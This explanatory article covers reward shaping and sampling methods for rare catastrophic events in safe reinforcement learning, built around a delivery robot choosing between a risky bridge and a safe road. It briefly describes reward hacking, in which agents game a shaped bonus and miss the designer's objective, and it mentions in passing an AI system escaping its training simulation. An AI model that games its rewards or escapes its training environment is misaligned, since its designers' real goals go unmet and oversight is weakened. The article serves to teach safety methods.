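# Reward shaping for rare catastrophic events in safe reinforcement learning

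## Reinforcement learning and what counts as a rare catastrophe

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training an agent by trial and error. The agent, which may be a robot or a piece of software, acts in an environment, receives numerical scores for the results, and adjusts its behaviour to raise them. Safe reinforcement learning studies agents that must also meet safety requirements during training, after deployment, or both. Some of its hardest cases involve harms so rare that the agent has very little experience of them to learn from, such as a collision once in many millions of miles. Designers therefore try to teach the agent about the danger in other ways: a penalty for the accident, a smaller penalty for coming near one, a learned warning signal, a formal rule, or a limit on average harm.

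### States, actions and rewards

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process, which *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes in detail. At each time step $t$, the agent observes a state $s_t$, which contains all the information from the past that helps predict what comes next. The agent chooses an action $a_t$, and the environment moves to a new state $s_{t+1}$, usually with some randomness, and returns a numerical reward $r_t$. A policy $\pi(a|s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state, and training changes the policy. In many tasks, the interaction stops when the system enters a terminal state, after which the agent receives no more reward. One run from a starting state to a terminal state is called an episode.

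The agent's aim is a high return, the sum of rewards from now on, with later rewards counting for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 received 15 steps from now counts as 0.86. In short tasks of known length, a designer can set $\gamma = 1$.

Because the environment is random, the same policy produces different returns from one run to the next. The value function $V_\pi(s)$ is the average of these returns, or the expected return, from state $s$ under policy $\pi$. $Q_\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return when the agent first takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows $\pi$. Averaging matters for safety because an outcome with probability one in a million gets a weight of one in a million, however bad it is.

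Two ways of learning come up again and again in the safety literature. Q-learning keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ for every pair of state and action, and after each step moves it a little towards what the agent has just observed:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

Here $s'$ is the new state and $\eta$ is the learning rate. If $s'$ is terminal, the term with the maximum drops out and the estimate moves towards $r$ alone. If the estimates are stored in a table, the learning rates shrink at a suitable pace, and the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, the estimates converge to the values of the best policy. To keep trying all the actions, the agent usually takes a random action with some small probability $\epsilon$ and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimate. When there are too many states for a table, a neural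 network is used instead, and convergence is no longer guaranteed.

Policy-gradient methods skip the table and adjust the parameters $\theta$ of the policy directly, in the direction that raises the expected return $J(\theta)$:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, G_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)\Big]$$

The simplest version, REINFORCE, runs one episode and makes each action in it more likely if a positive return followed and less likely if a negative return followed. Estimates from single episodes are very noisy.

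### A bridge and a road

Take a delivery robot that must reach a customer on the far side of a river. Each episode contains one decision. The robot can cross a bridge, which is fast and pays a reward of 10, but with probability 0.001 it falls in and earns nothing. Or it can go round by a road, which is slower, pays 8, and carries no risk. The values of the two actions are

$$Q(\text{bridge}) = 0.999 \times 10 + 0.001 \times 0 = 9.99, \qquad Q(\text{road}) = 8.$$

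So the policy that maximizes the robot's reward is to take the bridge every time. Even a perfect learner with unlimited experience would settle on this policy, because in a fall the robot loses only the 10 it would have earned on that trip. The robot would prefer the road only if more than one trip in five ended in the river, since $10(1-p) = 8$ gives $p = 0.2$.

The designer presumably sees it differently. A fall destroys the robot and may injure someone below, and a fleet that makes 1,000 crossings a day will lose one robot a day on average. The rewards of 10 and 8 are the task reward, which is the reward for doing the job before anyone adds anything for safety. The true objective is what the designer wants, deliveries with almost no falls, and in this example no number in the training signal measures falls.

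### What counts as a catastrophe

A catastrophe is an event so harmful that the designer wants its probability near zero. Mathematically, it is entry into an unsafe state that ends the episode. For the robot, that state is being in the river. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016) use a similar definition in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*. They assume a known set of catastrophe states, which a good policy would visit rarely or never, and add a set of danger states, which are fewer than some fixed number of steps from a catastrophe. This depends on the world changing gradually. As they put it, a car "cannot be parked this second, underwater one second later". If any state could follow any other, every state would be a danger state and the label would be useless. For the robot, every position on the bridge is a danger state, and if the number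 of steps is large enough, so is the depot where it starts.

One can also attach the label to actions. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022) uses a function that marks each state-action pair as safe or unsafe, and calls the unsafe pairs catastrophic. Its example of a rare event is a dog jumping in front of a car. This approach suits cases where a single identifiable action causes the damage, but it fits the bridge less well. A yes-or-no label must either mark "take the bridge" as unsafe, though it ends well 999 times in 1,000, or mark it as safe, though it sometimes destroys the robot. If the label applies to states, only the fall counts as the catastrophe, and the risk of taking the bridge remains a probability.

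The designer, not the environment, determines which states belong in the unsafe set. *Trial without Error* (2017) points out that nothing is truly catastrophic in the Atari games used for its experiments, so the researchers stipulated some catastrophes. In Road Runner, the catastrophe was losing a life on the first level. In Pong, it was moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen, which does no harm in the ordinary game. The Pong catastrophe is "locally avoidable", meaning the agent can escape by moving up at the last moment. The fall from the bridge is not locally avoidable, because the robot has no further choice to make once it is on the span. Any caution has to come at the depot, before there is anything alarming to observe.

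Ending the episode at a catastrophe changes the agent's incentives. If the agent would otherwise have kept earning positive rewards, losing them acts as a mild penalty. But some tasks give a reward of −1 for every step until the agent reaches its goal, a common way to encourage short routes. In such a task, an agent 20 steps from the goal gets a return of −20 (without discounting) if it reaches the goal, and −2 if it falls after two steps. Without an added penalty for the fall, falling gives the higher return.

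Failure probability is the chance that a given policy causes a catastrophe in one episode:

$$p(\pi) = \Pr{}_{\pi}(\text{the episode enters an unsafe state}).$$

A failure probability is defined only for a policy in a particular environment. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, write it for a trained agent as $p = \mathbb{E}[c(X,Z)]$. Here $X$ is the starting condition, such as the shape of the track in a driving simulator, $Z$ is all the remaining randomness in the agent and its surroundings, and $c$ is 1 if the episode contains a catastrophic failure and 0 otherwise. Changing the mix of starting conditions can change $p$ even if the agent stays the same.

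*Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings* (2020) predicts a slightly different quantity, the sum of the probabilities of being in a catastrophic state at each step of a trajectory. If a catastrophe ends the episode and counts once, this sum equals the failure probability. If the episode continues after a catastrophe, the sum is the expected number of steps spent in catastrophic states, which can exceed 1.

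If the robot's policy takes the bridge in a fraction $b$ of episodes, its failure probability is $0.001b$. This is 0.001 if it always crosses and 0 if it always takes the road. Suppose the robot has learned to prefer the road but still picks at random in a tenth of its episodes to explore. Half of the random picks are the bridge, so $b = 0.05$ and the failure probability is one in 20,000. Turning exploration off reduces this to zero without changing the learned values.

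### Rare, severe and sparse

An event is rare if its probability is low and severe if its harm is large. A reward is sparse if it is zero almost everywhere, so that the agent seldom gets feedback. Rarity, severity and sparsity often occur together in real accidents, and writers on the subject tend to conflate them, but each can occur without the others.

An experiment by Uesato and colleagues shows rarity without the other two. They trained a simulated humanoid to stand without falling. After 300,000 episodes of training, the agent fell about once in every 110,000 episodes, making its fall about a hundred times rarer than the robot's. The falls hurt nobody because the body exists only in a physics simulator. The reward is not sparse either, because the agent earns it by standing, which it does nearly all the time.

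Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes a robot that learns quickly by crashing repeatedly during training, as an example of harm that is severe but not rare. The damage is real, but the robot learns quickly because it gets plenty of feedback about it.

A small grid world in Murphy's textbook isolates the problem of sparse rewards. It has five positions in a line, with a terminal state at each end. Entering one of these ends gives a reward of 1, and every other move gives 0. Nothing in it is harmful, and success is not rare, since a competent agent reaches the goal every time. The only difficulty is that the agent is slow to learn the value of earlier moves. In Murphy's worked run of Q-learning, with $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\eta = 1$, the agent happens to reach the goal in the first episode and learns a value of 1 for the move into it. The move before that gets its value of 0.9 only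 in the second episode, and the first move gets its value of 0.81 only in the third.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Extra rewards for progress help when rewards are sparse, but they don't address harm that no reward measures. A heavy penalty discourages a severe outcome, but the outcome remains rare, so the agent still has few chances to learn from it.

How rare a catastrophe must be to be acceptable depends on how severe it is. Uesato and colleagues imagine a car company that decides a single at-fault accident outweighs the benefits of 100 million miles of faultless driving. If each mile brings a benefit of 1 and $p$ is the probability of an at-fault accident per mile, the net benefit per mile is about $1 - 10^8 p$, which is negative when $p$ exceeds $10^{-8}$. The 100 million figure is hypothetical, but the example shows that an event hardly any driver would ever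 see can still determine whether the car should be on the road.

The danger in the bridge example is rare and severe. The task reward is not sparse, since every successful trip gives some reward. Information about the danger is sparse, however, because 999 in 1,000 crossings look just like crossings of a sound bridge.

### During training and after deployment

Bista distinguishes training-time safety, which rules out unsafe exploration while the agent learns, from deployment safety, which concerns the policy the designer releases. A method can provide either without the other.

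The conflict is greatest during training. Q-learning's guarantee requires the agent to keep trying every action, including crossing the bridge. If the robot learns on the real river and takes the bridge in half of 10,000 episodes, the designer should expect about five falls before it is ready for work. In a simulator, the same five falls use a little computing time. Lipton and colleagues note that lives lost in Atari are inconsequential, but robots are expensive. Catastrophes are therefore acceptable when training in a simulator, but none is acceptable after deployment, when the robot is on a real bridge.

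Training in simulation also requires the simulated bridge to collapse about as often as the real one, and in the same circumstances. If the simulator omits collapses, the robot can train for a million episodes without an accident and learn a strong preference for the bridge before it is deployed.

A robot can also train safely and still be unsafe once deployed. Suppose a supervisor stands at the depot throughout training and turns the robot back whenever it heads for the bridge. Training on the real river is then safe, but unless those interventions also change what the robot learns, it may still head for the bridge once the supervisor is gone.

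### Adding to the task reward

Reward shaping adds extra rewards or penalties to the task reward to guide learning. In Murphy's notation, the agent trains on $r' = r + F$, where $r$ is the task reward and $F$ is the designer's addition. The original motive was to help with sparse rewards, since $F$ can reward an agent that seldom reaches the goal for getting closer. For safety, $F$ can instead penalise a catastrophe or entry into a danger state, but the penalty must be large enough to change the agent's choice. The risk is that the agent learns to maximise $r'$ in a way the designer did not intend. Murphy gives the example of a soccer-playing agent that gets a bonus for touching the ball and may learn to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win. Scoring well on the given reward while failing the true objective is called gaming, or reward hacking. Safety signals can be gamed too. Suppose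 the designer of the delivery robot tries to teach caution by giving it a reward of 1 each time it approaches the bridge and backs away. With no limit on episode length and no discounting, the robot can approach and retreat 20 times, collect 20, and then cross the bridge for an expected total of 29.99, with the same failure probability of 0.001.

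## Why rare events teach an agent so little, and how sampling can help

Suppose the designer of the delivery robot gives it a cost signal alongside the reward, equal to 1 when the robot falls into the river and 0 otherwise. The signal measures the right thing, but the robot will still learn very little from it. The robot may never fall during training, or it may fall long after the decision that led to the fall. Falls also become rarer as the robot improves, so it can forget what it learned from them. If the robot practises in a simulator built from its own experience, that simulator may contain no falls. Each of these problems can occur without the others.

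### The event may never happen

The chance that $n$ crossings pass without a fall is $0.999^n$, which is 0.61 for 500 crossings. About three in five robots trained on 500 crossings would therefore collect the same cost data as a robot on a bridge that cannot fail, and no learning algorithm could use those data to distinguish the two bridges. For a 95% chance of at least one fall, the robot needs about 3,000 crossings. If it already prefers the road and takes the bridge only when exploring, in 5% of episodes, it needs about 60,000 episodes.

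One fall is not enough either. Suppose the robot tries to estimate the failure probability $p$ of always crossing by counting falls, and wants a standard error of 10% of the true value. The number of crossings it needs is

$$n = \frac{1-p}{0.1^2\,p} = \frac{0.999}{0.01 \times 0.001} = 99{,}900.$$

With fewer crossings, the estimate fluctuates widely. A Q-learner that tracks the cost with a learning rate of 0.1 raises its estimate from 0 to 0.1 after the first fall, a hundred times the true value of 0.001. Each safe crossing then multiplies the estimate by 0.9. After 44 of them it is below 0.001, and it keeps shrinking until the next fall, on average another 1,000 crossings later, so the estimate is nearly always much too high or much too low.

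Policy-gradient methods also learn slowly from rare failures. If each episode fails with probability $p$ and only the failing episodes contribute to the safety part of the gradient, $N$ episodes supply about $pN$ useful terms, and the relative error in estimating that part shrinks as $1/\sqrt{pN}$. An agent therefore needs ten times as many episodes to learn equally well about an accident that is ten times rarer.

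Henry Liu and Shuo Feng named this problem the curse of rarity in a 2024 article on autonomous vehicles. They argue that safety-critical driving events are rare and that the situations in which they arise vary along many dimensions. Most driving data therefore carry very little information about these events, and a deep network has trouble learning from so little. The variety of situations makes driving harder than the bridge example, where the robot has only one way to fail and the designer can count the failures. A car can collide in countless combinations of speed, position, weather and other people's behaviour, so even a large collection of accidents holds few examples of any one kind.

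### The harm comes late

In Murphy's grid world, Q-learning spread the value of the goal back by only one move per episode. Information about a rare harm spreads back even more slowly, because safe episodes dilute it.

Suppose the crossing takes three moves. The robot makes its only decision at the depot, before the first move, and can fall only on the last. Q-learning estimates the future cost of each move with a learning rate of 0.1. A fall raises the estimate for the last move from 0 to 0.1. On the next crossing, which is safe, the estimate for the middle move rises to 0.01, and on the one after that, the estimate for the first move rises to 0.001. If the robot doesn't fall again, the estimate for the first move, which is the one it can act on, peaks at about 0.03 some 20 crossings after the fall. On a longer bridge, the peak would be later and lower.

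REINFORCE avoids this chain by using the return of the whole episode, but it applies that return to every action the agent took. If a trip of 200 actions ends in the river, the update treats the 199 harmless actions much like the decision to take the bridge. These errors cancel over many episodes, since the harmless actions also appear in trips that end well, but this takes a long time because falls are so rare.

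Discounting also reduces the weight of delayed harm. At $\gamma = 0.99$, harm that occurs 500 steps after the action counts for less than 1% of its size, and harm that occurs after the episode ends counts for nothing. If each crossing wears down a cable that snaps a month later under somebody else, the robot's training data contain no link between the crossings and the collapse.

Agents that plan or practise inside a learned simulator, called a world model, face a further cut-off. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (Shmueli and Shperberg, 2026) trains teams of agents mostly in a world model that runs 14 steps ahead, and a separate network estimates all the cost beyond that point. Any error in that estimate goes straight into the agents' training signal. A harm 15 steps away therefore affects the agents' choices only if the network has already learned about it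 from runs that started closer to the danger.

### Success removes the data

Many agents learn from a replay buffer, a store of recent experience from which the training algorithm draws random batches. Suppose the robot's buffer holds its last 100,000 episodes. While the robot always takes the bridge, the buffer contains about 100 falls. The number drops to about five once the robot prefers the road and explores in a tenth of its episodes, and to zero after the designer turns exploration off. The simulated humanoid of Uesato and colleagues fell once in about 110,000 episodes after training, so a buffer of the same size would contain no falls about 40% of the time.

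Having no falls left in the buffer does no harm to an agent that keeps its estimates in a table, because the entry for the bridge changes only when the robot takes the bridge. But a neural network computes all its estimates from shared parameters, so every update for the road can also shift the estimate for the bridge slightly, and without examples of falls, nothing corrects the drift. The robot may return to the bridge, fall, learn to avoid it and forget again, a cycle that Lipton and colleagues call the Sisyphean curse.

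The designer could keep old failures in the buffer permanently to reduce forgetting, but those failures come from an earlier, clumsier policy. A driving agent that used to crash by missing the bend may, once it is nearly competent, crash only when a rare combination of events occurs, and the old data may contain little information about that combination.

### A learned model can leave the event out

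A world model learns to predict the next state, the reward and the cost from recorded experience. If the recordings contain no accident, the model has no reason to predict a cost for one. Shmueli and Shperberg show what can follow with an example of a single decision. The safe action has reward 0 and cost 0, and the unsafe action has reward 1 and cost 1. The agent must keep its average cost at 0. It scores each action by

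$$\hat r(a) - \beta\, \hat c(a),$$

where $\hat r$ and $\hat c$ are the reward and cost that the model predicts. The number $\beta$ is a multiplier, a weight on cost that training raises for as long as the real, measured cost is above the limit.

Now suppose the model predicts the rewards correctly but has never seen the unsafe event, so that $\hat c = 0$ for both actions. The safe action scores $0 - \beta \times 0 = 0$ and the unsafe action scores $1 - \beta \times 0 = 1$, whatever $\beta$ is. The agent picks the unsafe action and the real cost comes out as 1. With a step size of $\alpha$, the multiplier then moves to

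$$\beta_{k+1} = \beta_k + \alpha(1 - 0) = \beta_k + \alpha.$$

The same thing happens at every later step, so the multiplier grows without limit and the policy never changes. The training algorithm detects the violation every time because it measures the real cost, but the agent has no way to tell which action would reduce the violation.

The same can happen to the robot. A model trained on 500 safe crossings predicts a reward of 10 and a cost of 0 for the bridge, and a reward of 8 and a cost of 0 for the road. The bridge scores 2 higher than the road whatever the multiplier $\beta$. If the model had predicted a cost of 0.0001 for the bridge, ten times too low, the road would score higher once $\beta$ passed 20,000. A large enough multiplier can make up for a cost estimate that is far too low, but not for an estimate of exactly zero.

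The models in these experiments made the milder error of underestimating cost. In 17 of 18 runs, they predicted less cost over the 14-step window than the real system produced, and the exception had almost no real cost. The shortfall was 33% in a StarCraft battle between teams of eight and 35% for a two-legged running robot. Costs in these tasks are frequent, however. In the StarCraft battle, agents that ignored cost averaged 5.28 out of a possible 8, mostly from lost units, and the multiplier reduced this to 2.05 despite the model's errors. Shmueli and Shperberg prove that the method fails when the model misses an event entirely, but their experiments do not test how often this happens with rare events.

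### Making the fall common in simulation

In a simulator, the designer can make the fall as common as she likes and correct for it afterwards. Statisticians call this importance sampling. Let $p(x)$ be the true probability of an outcome $x$, and $q(x)$ the probability that the simulator uses. The average of any quantity $f$ is

$$\mathbb{E}_p[f] = \sum_x p(x) f(x) = \sum_x q(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\, f(x) = \mathbb{E}_q[w f], \qquad w(x) = \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}.$$

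The simulator can draw outcomes from $q$ and still get the right average if it weights each outcome by $w$. This only requires $q$ to give some probability to every outcome that contributes to the average under $p$.

Let the simulated robot fall in one crossing in ten instead of one in a thousand. Each fall gets the weight $0.001/0.1 = 0.01$, and each safe crossing gets $0.999/0.9 = 1.11$. The weighted averages of cost and reward are

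$$0.1 \times 0.01 \times 1 + 0.9 \times 1.11 \times 0 = 0.001,$$
$$0.1 \times 0.01 \times 0 + 0.9 \times 1.11 \times 10 = 9.99,$$

which are the true values. Without the weights, the robot would believe that the bridge pays only 9. If the simulator made it fall in 30% of crossings, the bridge would seem to pay 7 and the robot would switch to the road, but only because it had learned about a bridge that does not exist.

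The cost of one natural crossing has a variance of about 0.001. The weighted cost of one simulated crossing has a variance of $0.1 \times 0.01^2 - 0.001^2 = 0.000009$, which is 111 times smaller. For a standard error of 10%, the robot therefore needs 900 simulated crossings instead of 99,900 natural ones.

The variance of the reward estimate rises by the same factor, from about 0.1 to about 11.1, because a tenth of the simulated crossings now earn nothing and the rest are weighted more heavily to compensate. How often to simulate the fall therefore depends on how much the fall contributes to what the robot is trying to learn.

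Frank, Mannor and Precup built a method on this idea in *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events* (2008). They oversampled rare events to estimate the value of a fixed policy, and divided the value of each state into a part that comes from rare events, $T(s)$, and a part that comes from everything else, $U(s)$. Siew, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *FIRE*, extended the method to Q-learning, where the policy keeps changing. The simulator produces the rare event after state $s$ with probability

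$$\hat p(s) = \frac{|T(s)|}{|T(s)| + |U(s)|},$$

kept away from 0 and 1 by a small margin so that the weights stay bounded. The algorithm starts with $\hat p = 0.5$ and revises it as its estimates of $T$ and $U$ improve. In the Q-learning update, the weight multiplies the observed target:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\,\big[\,w\,(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')) - Q(s,a)\,\big].$$

With the robot's original task reward, this rule would rarely sample falls. A fall has a reward of 0, so it contributes $0.001 \times 0 = 0$ to the value of the bridge, and $\hat p$ drops to its lowest permitted level. If a fall had a reward of −10,000, it would contribute −10, compared with 9.99 from the safe crossings, and about half the simulated crossings would end in a fall. The rule favors events that have a large effect on the value, so the designer must first give the catastrophe a large penalty.

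FIRE's own application is a network of small servers near mobile phone users. As a user moves, the operator decides which server should run the user's service and whether to pay for a backup on another one. Servers fail with probability 0.01 per time step, whatever the operator does. In a simulation with nine servers and a failure cost of 15,000, the algorithm learned a value of −15.1 for one decision with a backup on a different server. The value was −75.2 without a backup and −81.2 with the backup on the same server as the service. In both of these cases, the user loses service if the server running it fails.

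Siew and colleagues compared FIRE with ordinary Q-learning that met failures at their natural rate. FIRE had lower average costs, and much lower costs during failures in the nine-server task, although its backups added costs at other times. The comparison does not isolate rarity as the cause of the difference. Failures occurred every hundred steps, ten times as often as the robot's fall, and in the smaller task the ordinary learners ended up with a nearly random policy that also moved services needlessly. They evidently had trouble learning the task in general, perhaps because an occasional cost in the thousands makes every estimate noisy.

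### Replaying and restarting

A designer who cannot control how often rare events occur can still choose which experience the agent learns from. If one crossing in a thousand in the replay buffer ends in a fall, a random batch of 256 crossings contains no fall 77% of the time. Prioritised replay draws some transitions more often, usually those where the agent's estimate was furthest from what happened, and uses importance weights to correct the resulting bias.

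Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, used it to train a simulated car on 1,300 scenes from recorded city traffic. The car receives a reward for driving well and a separate cost for risk, which combines the probability of a collision with the estimated harm to the people involved. This cost was close to zero nearly all the time, with occasional spikes. Each transition $i$ gets the priority

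$$p_i = \omega_r\,|\delta_{r,i}| + \omega_c\,|\delta_{c,i}|,$$

where $\delta_{r,i}$ and $\delta_{c,i}$ are the errors in the agent's predictions of reward and cost. The weights $\omega_r$ and $\omega_c$ add up to 1 and shift towards whichever error is larger, though neither can exceed five sixths.

Prioritized replay favors surprising moments, which are not always the dangerous ones. It often samples a near miss that the agent failed to predict. As the agent learns to predict the near miss, the prediction error shrinks and the method samples it less often, though it is as dangerous as before. This makes good use of training time, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent will retain what it learned.

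Li and Okhrin tested the trained cars on 75 new scenes. The average risk to other road users was lower with prioritised replay than without it at all three cost limits. It was 0.071 compared with 0.165 at the strictest limit, and 0.088 compared with 0.139 and 0.099 compared with 0.134 at the two looser limits. However, the standard deviations are about as large as the averages. When the car was trained to protect only itself, the average risk to others at the middle limit was higher with prioritised replay, at 0.157 compared with 0.128.

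Training episodes can also start near dangerous states. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Through Regret and State Restorations in Evaluation Stages* (Gros, Müller and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of this approach called RARE. During training, the algorithm stores states that appear informative, either because the network's value estimate jumps between one state and the next or because the agent has rarely visited similar states. It thins this archive to between 17 and 292 states, depending on the task. Every 10,000 episodes, it pauses training and runs the current policy many times from each archived state to measure its performance.

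RARE then estimates each state's regret, which is the gap between the best result it has measured in or near that state and the current result. One variant starts more episodes in high-regret states, and the other more often replays episodes that began in them. Regret works better than a plain measure of failure because some states are bad for any policy. On a map built to test this, a version without regret spent too much training on a narrow passage where even the best policy often fails. RARE also reserves a share of the training for the task's ordinary starting states so that the agent does not forget how to handle them.

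The test tasks were grid worlds, including Racetrack, where a car must reach a finish line without hitting a wall and its controls sometimes fail to respond. On one Racetrack map, RARE reached the goal with probability 0.74, compared with 0.5 for ordinary deep Q-learning and 0.65 for Go-Explore, an earlier method that restarts from rarely visited states without regard to safety. On an easier map, the methods performed about equally. The averages in the main experiments include only the training runs that found the goal, so they overstate the performance of any method that sometimes never finds it.

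Failure is common in these tasks. A car that reaches the goal with probability 0.74 fails in about a quarter of its attempts. Restarting would do little for the robot's bridge if the bridge gives way at random once in a thousand crossings, because starting the episode halfway across makes a collapse no more likely. Restarting helps when the danger depends on the state, for example if most falls happen when the deck is icy and the robot has been on an icy deck before. The probability estimates would also have to be more precise. During training, RARE's estimates of the probability of reaching the goal had an error tolerance of 0.05, which is too coarse to distinguish a failure probability of 0.001 from zero.

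*Lifting the RARE Algorithm to Continuous State and Action Spaces* (Scherer, 2025) adapted the method to simulated robots with continuous movements. The adapted method often raised the average probability of survival or made results less variable in a circle-driving task, but the size of the gain varied with the robot, the task and the reward.

### Allowing catastrophes before deployment

Both FIRE and RARE let the agent fail freely in simulation. *Online Learning 2*, a post describing an idea of Jessica Taylor's, formalizes this approach as a learning problem with two phases. During exploration, the learner may choose catastrophic options and see the consequences, because they happen only in a simulator or because a human overseer only judges what would have happened. During deployment, it must commit to one option that almost always avoids catastrophe.

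The setting is a bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly picks one of several options, called arms, and observes the payoff. Here each arm is a whole way of acting, such as "always take the bridge". The payoff is the reward minus $1/\tau$ times the risk of catastrophe, where $\tau$ is a small number called the risk tolerance. If the robot's rewards are scaled so that the bridge earns 1 and the road 0.8, and $\tau = 0.0001$, then the road is worth 0.8 and the bridge about $1 - 0.001/0.0001 = -9$. The road is clearly better, but a learner that samples situations as they naturally occur mostly sees the bridge yield 1 and occasionally about −10,000. The number of trials it needs to learn this grows with $1/\tau$.

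Taylor proposes sampling situations from a guess about where the catastrophes are. The guess may be poor, but for some known number $a$, it must give each situation at least $1/a$ of the probability that the situation has among actual catastrophes. Suppose the robot falls only when the bridge is icy, which happens on one trip in a thousand, and the designer suspects ice along with nine other conditions. If she simulates all ten equally often, one simulated crossing in ten ends in a fall, and $a$ is 10. The learner also caps the penalty for risky arms, which keeps the payoffs in a modest range. The number of trials then depends on $a$ instead of $1/\tau$, and Taylor proves that an arm close to the best in this modified problem is also close to the best in the original one.

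The post reports no experiment and acknowledges that its assumptions are hard to meet. The guess must contain a grain of truth for every arm, and at least one arm must carry no risk. The learner must know how often each situation will occur after deployment. The exploration phase must also be harmless, which it would not be if an AI system could escape its training simulation.

### What the designer has to know already

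When the designer simulates falls at a rate of 0.1 and weights them by 0.01, the estimated failure probability is 0.001 because she assumed that value when she set the weights. If the real bridge gives way twice in a thousand crossings, the estimate is still 0.001. This kind of importance sampling therefore cannot measure how dangerous the bridge is, but it helps an agent learn how to respond to a danger whose frequency the designer already knows. Learning how to respond is a real problem in FIRE, where the damage from a failure depends on where the service and its backup are.

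Prioritised replay needs neither a simulator nor a known probability, but the buffer must contain at least one fall. One fall can also change what a learned model predicts, and the multiplier can scale any predicted cost above zero. An agent can restart near a danger only if it has been there before and has either a simulator that can restore the state or a second policy that can travel back to it. Taylor's learner needs a simulator or an overseer, and the real cause must be among those the designer considered. If the designer has never thought of ice and the robot has never encountered any, all of these methods train the robot on a bridge without ice.

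Even if better sampling lets the robot estimate its chance of falling accurately, it still takes the bridge because the task reward contains no penalty for a fall.

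## How large a penalty for catastrophe must be

The simplest way to steer the robot away from the bridge is to give it a reward of $-C$ when it falls, where $C$ is the penalty. Nothing else changes. The bridge is then worth

$$Q(\text{bridge}) = 0.999 \times 10 - 0.001 \times C = 9.99 - 0.001C,$$

and the road is still worth 8. The two values are equal at $C = 1{,}990$, the break-even penalty. Below it the best policy takes the bridge every time, and above it the best policy takes the road every time. A penalty of 500 sounds severe next to a delivery reward of 10, but it only lowers the value of the bridge from 9.99 to 9.49, and the robot keeps crossing.

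The break-even penalty is about 200 times the task reward, even though the bridge earns only about 2 more than the road. The robot collects that 2 on nearly every trip and pays the penalty on one trip in a thousand. More generally, suppose one policy earns an average task reward of $V_1$ with failure probability $p_1$, and a safer one earns $V_2$ with failure probability $p_2$. The break-even penalty is

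$$C^* = \frac{V_1 - V_2}{p_1 - p_2}.$$

If the road also failed once in 2,000 trips while still earning 8 on average, $C^*$ would double to 3,980. The required penalty grows as the two risks get closer.

The penalty also determines how much risk the robot will accept. With a safe road worth 8, the robot crosses any bridge whose failure probability is below $2/(C+10)$. At $C = 10{,}000$, that threshold is about one in 5,000, so a fleet making 1,000 crossings a day on a bridge just below it would lose about one robot every five days on average. Making the robot refuse a risk of one in a billion requires a penalty of about two billion.

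Designers have often picked the penalty by hand. In *Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees for Autonomous Driving* (2019), a baseline agent received a reward of 1 for reaching its goal, a collision penalty that the researchers varied between 1 and 5, and a penalty of up to 0.05 per action. Larger collision penalties made the agent more cautious. But if a collision also forfeits the goal reward, an agent with both penalties at their maximum should accept a collision risk of up to one in 12 to save ten steps. Those steps would reduce its reward from 1 to 0.5, and $1 - p - 5p = 0.5$ gives $p = 1/12$.

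### A larger penalty does not replace data

It is tempting to think that a huge penalty makes up for the rarity of falls by making each one count for more. It does, but only up to a point. With failure probability $p$, the return from the bridge is 10 with probability $1-p$ and $-C$ with probability $p$. Its standard deviation is

$$\sigma = (C+10)\sqrt{p(1-p)},$$

and the road's advantage over the bridge is

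$$\Delta = 8 - 10(1-p) + pC = p(C+10) - 2.$$

How easily the robot can detect this advantage depends on its size relative to the noise:

$$\frac{\Delta}{\sigma} = \sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}} - \frac{2}{(C+10)\sqrt{p(1-p)}} < \sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}.$$

At $p = 0.001$, the ceiling is 0.0316 for any $C$. After $n$ crossings, the standard error of the average return is $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, so the advantage reaches two standard errors when $n = (2\sigma/\Delta)^2$. This is always more than $4(1-p)/p$, which is about 4,000 crossings at $p = 0.001$.

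| Penalty $C$ | Road's advantage | Standard deviation of the bridge's return | Crossings needed for two standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.01 | 64 | 161 million |
| 4,000 | 2.01 | 127 | 15,900 |
| 10,000 | 8.01 | 316 | 6,240 |
| 1,000,000 | 998.01 | 31,607 | 4,012 |

Raising the penalty from 2,000 to 10,000 helps greatly, because a penalty just above break-even leaves the two routes almost equal in value. Raising it from 10,000 to 1,000,000 reduces the number of crossings by about a third. Even after 4,000 crossings, there is a 1.8% chance that the robot has never fallen, in which case its estimate of the bridge's value is 10 regardless of the penalty.

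A larger penalty also doesn't deter the robot for much longer after a fall. If a Q-learner with a learning rate of 0.1 values the bridge at 10 and then falls, its estimate drops to −991 with $C = 10{,}000$. If all its later exploratory crossings are safe, the estimate is back above 8 after 59 of them. With $C = 1{,}000{,}000$, the estimate drops to −99,991 and is back above 8 after 103 crossings. Making the penalty a hundred times larger therefore makes the robot prefer the road for only 44 more crossings.

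Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016), in *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, made a related argument about variance. They consider a car learning to overtake. An episode with an accident has return $-r$, and every other episode has a return between −1 and 1. Accidents with probability $p$ therefore contribute $-pr$ to the average. If this term is small, the car may prefer a reckless policy that completes more overtakes, so to keep the accident probability at or below $p$ the designer must set $r$ much larger than $1/p$. Their lemma gives a lower bound on the variance of the return $R$:

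$$\mathrm{Var}[R] \ge pr^2 - \big(pr + (1-p)\big)^2 \approx pr^2 \quad \text{for } r \ge 1/p.$$

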